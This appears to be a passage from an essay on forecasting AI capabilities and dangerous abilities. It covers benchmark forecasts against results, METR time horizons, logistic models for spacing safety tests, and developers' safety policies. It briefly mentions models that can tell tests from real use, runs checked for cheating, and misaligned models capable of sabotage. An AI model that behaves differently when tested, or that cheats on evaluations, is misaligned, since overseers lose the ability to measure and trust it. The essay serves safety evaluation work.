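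Other forecasters have made predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt describes forecasts he commissioned for MMLU and for MATH, a set of competition problems. After a year, the real scores were far above what the forecasters had thought likely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extended trends to forecast results on three of the same tests for January 2026. Where that paper gave two forecasts for a test, the table uses the higher one, which assumes that developers work hard to get the best out of a model.

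| Test | Best score when the survey began | Survey's median forecast | Trend forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
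| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

(The first column includes results from OpenAI's o3 where available. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of its seven tasks.) The trend forecast was that models would match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, which was about a year too late. Both sets of forecasts were too low for Cybench and too high for SWE-Bench Verified.

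Models could already do part of every test in the table, so these forecasts concern the growth of abilities rather than their first appearance. The blog Planned Obsolescence made forecasts closer to the strong hypothesis. In January 2026 its author named ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. One failure wouldn't discredit an 80% forecast, but if all five such forecasts were well judged and independent, AI would fail three or more of the tasks only 6% of the time. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that by August AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than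 the author had predicted.

A precise trend can fail too. METR measures how long the tasks that models complete half the time would take a skilled person. It first found that this length was doubling every seven months, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that newer data put the doubling time at about three and a half months. Starting from one-hour tasks, the old trend reaches about 3.3 hours after a year, and the new one about 10.8 hours.

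Forecasters may accurately predict a test score that doesn't measure what they care about. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the example of IQ tests, which may not measure in a language model what they measure in people. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

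### Knowing the parts without foreseeing the whole

Dirac thought physicists already had every law that chemistry needed, yet for decades they could calculate very little with them. Shalizi's notebook suggests one reason not to expect more from such laws. "Predict" can mean foreseeing something new or deducing something already known, and scientists usually invent a theory of the parts to explain what they have already observed. Chemists knew that hydrogen atoms bond before Heitler and London showed why, just as Nanda and colleagues had a network that could add before they worked out how it did so.

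On the other hand, people can often predict what a system will do without reducing it to its parts. Krakauer and colleagues point out that engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics, and that economists can predict recessions, imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following every individual. Mendeleev predicted germanium's properties decades before anyone could explain the periodic table with electrons, and Hempel and Oppenheim used this case against Broad. Forecasts based on hints are also made from compute and test scores alone, without examining individual neurons. A developer who wants a warning may therefore do better to look for regularities of this kind than to wait for a full explanation of the network.

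Reduction has one practical benefit in AI that it lacked in chemistry. Anyone with a language model's parameters can calculate its answer to a given question with little compute, by running the model. Generating 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each with the largest GPT-3 model takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute used to train it. But the model has to exist first, and somebody has to think of the questions.

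### Where the comparison breaks down

Chemists in 1925 had the periodic table and useful rules for whole families of substances, but not the law that governs electrons in a molecule. AI developers have the opposite problem. Havlík quotes Anthropic researchers who say they know exactly what arithmetic each neuron does but "don't understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see". Krakauer and colleagues add that there is no theory of capabilities that predicts which tasks a model can master just by growing and which require a change in its internal structure.

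In 1927, physicists used the new laws of quantum mechanics to explain the chemical bond. AI researchers can't expect a similar breakthrough, because they already know the rules that govern a model's parts. They need something more like the periodic table, which chemists found before anyone knew that electrons existed. AI researchers may likewise not need a full explanation in terms of a model's parts first.

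Another difference is that AI abilities, unlike the properties of silver chloride, depend partly on what developers decide to train, so forecasting an ability partly means forecasting those decisions. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic often puts SWE-Bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures but not on a fourth, which was based on a coding test called WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on, which may be why progress there didn't speed up.

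As Krakauer and colleagues note, scaling up a model changes a vast collection of interdependent text, parameters or both, so scale is not a single quantity like temperature. Water boils at the same temperature each time it is heated under the same pressure, but two developers who increase compute by the same factor may get different abilities. Training towards tasks matters less for unplanned tendencies, such as the malice that followed fine-tuning on insecure code. Nobody chose these tendencies as targets, which makes them a little more like the properties of a chemical compound.

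Finally, AI researchers have much less time to explain a system before developers replace it. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists eight models that set a new record on its index of general ability between April 2025 and March 2026. Physicists spent six years improving Heitler and London's calculation for the hydrogen molecule, which did not change in that time. A team that spent six years explaining GPT-3 would be explaining a model that developers had replaced many times over. Some of the work would still apply to newer models, since mechanisms such as induction heads recur in transformers of many sizes. The fast pace also exposes bad forecasts sooner. People who underestimated progress on Cybench found out within about a year, whereas for decades nobody could test Broad's claim about silver chloride by direct calculation.

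## What follows for forecasting dangerous capabilities?

Ganguli and colleagues saw a danger in the fact that loss falls smoothly as models grow while abilities develop unevenly. The reliable fall in loss gives a company good reason to pay for a bigger model, but the company may discover a harmful ability only after training the model, or even after releasing it.

Schaeffer and colleagues give some grounds for optimism, because if a jump comes from the scoring rule, a developer can see the improvement earlier by using a score that gives partial credit. Ganguli and colleagues described a failure of prediction and Schaeffer and colleagues explained part of it, so the two positions are compatible. Researchers have since used hints to forecast performance in mathematics and general knowledge, but not dangerous capabilities.

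In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think AI progress could slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Testing has also become less reliable because more models can tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

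### A forecast has to arrive in time

Language models' abilities are at most weakly emergent, but this is little comfort to a forecaster. A deduction helps only if someone finishes it early enough to act on it. In symbols, a forecast is useful if

f + d < a

where f is the date of the forecast, d is the time it takes to prepare safeguards, and a is the date when the first model with the ability is ready.

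Suppose that deriving an ability from a planned model's design would take two years, but training the model takes six months. The ability will appear unpredicted, and at first the developer will be no better off than if the ability were strongly emergent. The difference matters later, because researchers can speed up a slow derivation but not an impossible one.

Even testing a finished model takes time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day. In practice the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

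### When partial success does no harm

A project like the 20-step cyberattack fails if any step fails, so a score that gives partial credit can't replace an all-or-nothing one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines one of its thresholds in all-or-nothing terms. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to develop and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have needed one of a few hundred leading specialists.

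A developer can report both kinds of score. The table shows an invented project with ten equally hard stages, in which one failure ends the attempt.

| Chance of completing each stage | Whole project succeeds | Average stages completed before a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 3% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 |

The middle column measures the harm. The last column gives earlier warning, because it is already rising while the whole project almost always fails.

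Some stages of a real project are much harder than others, so a model's average success rate across stages can mislead. Suppose a model completes nine of ten stages 95% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. Its average is 86%, which would suggest a 22% chance of finishing the project if the stages were equally hard, but the true chance is 3%. If the next model completes the tenth stage 90% of the time, the average rises only to about 95%, while the chance of finishing rises to 57%. A developer therefore needs a separate score for each stage and should watch the weakest one most closely.

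The weakest stage also depends on who is using the model. Someone who can do the tenth stage without help has a 63% chance of success with the first model, but a test of the model alone would not measure this.

### How far apart should tests be?

Suppose a model's chance of completing a dangerous task follows a logistic curve with a slope of 4 for each tenfold increase in compute:

P = σ(4C + b)

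Forecasters fit this sigmoid to benchmark scores. C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. Suppose a company tests a model, finds that it succeeds 5% of the time, and then tests a model with four times the compute.

1. A success rate of 5% means that the number inside σ is −2.94.
2. The logarithm of 4 is 0.60, so fourfold compute adds 4 × 0.60 = 2.41.
3. The new number is about −0.54, and σ(−0.54) is 37%.

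The ability has gone from rare to fairly dependable between two consecutive tests, even though the curve is smooth. The result also depends heavily on the slope, which the company may not know. The table gives the success rate at the next test when the rate at the first is 5%.

| Increase in compute between tests | Slope 2 | Slope 4 | Slope 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 9% | 15% | 37% |
| Fourfold | 15% | 37% | 87% |
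| Sixfold | 20% | 54% | 96% |

A company can allow for this by acting at a lower score. Suppose it wants stronger safeguards in place before the success rate passes 20%. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alarm level and the company doesn't test again for a full interval. With a slope of 4, the company must set the alarm at 7% if it tests at every doubling of compute, 2.2% if it tests at every fourfold increase, and 1.1% if it tests at every sixfold increase. If compute also doubles while engineers are building the safeguards, a company that tests at every fourfold increase must set the alarm at 0.7%.

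Such low rates are hard to measure. A model that succeeds 2.2% of the time has about a one in nine chance of scoring zero in 100 attempts. With 300 attempts, this would almost never happen. If the slope were 8, the alarm for fourfold testing would have to be set at 0.2%, and testers would need about 500 attempts to expect one success. Wider spacing therefore means fewer tests, but each one needs more attempts.

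If every model so far has scored zero, the company has to estimate the slope from something small models can partly do, such as single stages of the task or versions with hints.

### What companies have promised

Developers once wrote intervals like these into their safety policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so a company that triples both its compute and its efficiency has a ninefold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, with alarms set low enough to catch a model that might cross a threshold before the next test. Anthropic chose a fourfold interval. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since revised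 their frameworks.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also required a sixfold margin in compute between a warning and the threshold. With tests at every fourfold increase, the company could have as little as a 1.5-fold increase in which to prepare. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to its changelog, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the margin precisely. Anthropic also tested models after a set period of improvements made since pretraining, and it lengthened that period from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left the distance to judgement.

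The current version, in force since July 2026, has no compute interval or numerical margin. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it decides that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research, it must do the same within 30 days. The company says it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead.

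This is more flexible than a fixed list of tests, and the reasons for it are sensible. But with a calendar schedule, capabilities can change more between reports when progress speeds up. Anthropic gives a ninefold annual increase in effective compute as an example of normal progress, and an 81-fold increase as an example of double that rate. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. With a slope of 4, an ability that starts at 5% would reach 26% in the first case and 71% in the second. The extra analyses between reports are meant to prevent such surprises, but they depend on the company noticing that a model is significantly more capable.

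AI progress could speed up. Anthropic considers one of its thresholds met if it observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress or expects it to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

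Here a company acted on a forecast before its tests had shown the capability, as a warning system should allow. But outsiders have little chance to check the forecast. An external study that found AI might be doubling Anthropic's rate of progress appeared only in heavily redacted form, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

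An accurate warning also doesn't guarantee a pause. Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The company commits to delaying development where necessary if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments that it can't yet match. In other cases it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

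Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt at a smoother measure. METR gives AI models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, roughly

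P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 0.7, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do. It isn't the time for which a model can work unattended, since models usually finish much faster than people.

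The measure is useful for forecasting because the tasks range from short to long, so METR can estimate a horizon for a model that fails every month-long task from its results on shorter ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that rate continues, models will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in roughly nine months.

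The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

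The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can also add different amounts of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolates from progress between 3 and 30 minutes will overestimate how quickly models progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

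The longest tasks give the least certain results. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous record. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative, but noted that the estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, but the tasks had changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

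A model's horizon for software is weak evidence of its horizon for other kinds of work. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. A forecaster worried about biological weapons would need a separate set of tasks, including ones that require judgement in a laboratory.

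METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures come from converting a general index of ability into time horizons, which may explain some of the gap. Employees may also set tasks that nobody could finish as described, which would shorten the internal horizons. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can take over.

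On tasks that need judgement, progress is harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Some dangerous work may resemble METR's tidy tasks more than ordinary office work does. An attacker, for example, can check automatically whether a break-in has worked and keep trying. Long horizons on software tasks may therefore matter more for cyberattacks than Naam's comparison implies.

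### Jumps without a bigger model

Forecasts based on training compute are about the next model, but an existing model can also gain abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that techniques applied after pretraining account for a growing share of the improvement. People can also write better prompts or give a model new tools.

If a new tool helped as much as a fourfold increase in compute, it would take the ability in the logistic example from 5% to 37% without any training run. A company that scheduled its tests by compute alone would have no reason to test again. It could still restrict the model if it ran on the company's own servers, but not if anyone could download the parameters.

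Testers therefore have to guess how well other people will use a model. Anthropic's 2024 policy required its testers to put as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as a likely attacker would. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks to find the software and tools that help it perform best.

A developer can separate the two kinds of jump by testing both the old and new models with each set of tools, old and new. Suppose the old model succeeds 5% of the time with the old tools, and that the new tools alone or the new model alone would raise this to 15%. If the two improvements add up inside σ, the new model with the new tools should succeed about 37% of the time. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the bigger model must be making better use of the tools, and a forecaster who followed the trends in compute and tools separately would have missed this. A developer who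 tested only the new model with the new tools would see the 60% but couldn't tell where it came from.

### Abilities that nobody has listed

Every method so far requires someone to name the ability in advance. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. Other serious dangers may belong on the list. The company abandoned fixed tests in 2024 partly because, it said, they "may miss emerging risks". Emergent goals are especially hard to list because developers never intended them.

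Developers can look for unlisted abilities by paying people to misuse a model in any way they can think of, and by watching how customers use it. These methods find abilities in models that already exist, so they help developers discover an ability sooner after it appears but don't predict it.

It can, however, give a rough idea of how much the testers are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two independent teams search a model for harmful abilities. One finds 20 and the other 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the harmful abilities, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are still undiscovered.

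That figure is probably too low, because some abilities are harder to find than others and teams with similar training tend to overlook the same ones. A company could check its methods by recording each harmful ability found after a release and whether its list had included it. If half of them were missing from the list, larger safety margins on the listed abilities would not help with the rest. The company would need precautions that don't depend on knowing what a model can do, such as releasing it to a few users first and keeping the option to withdraw it.
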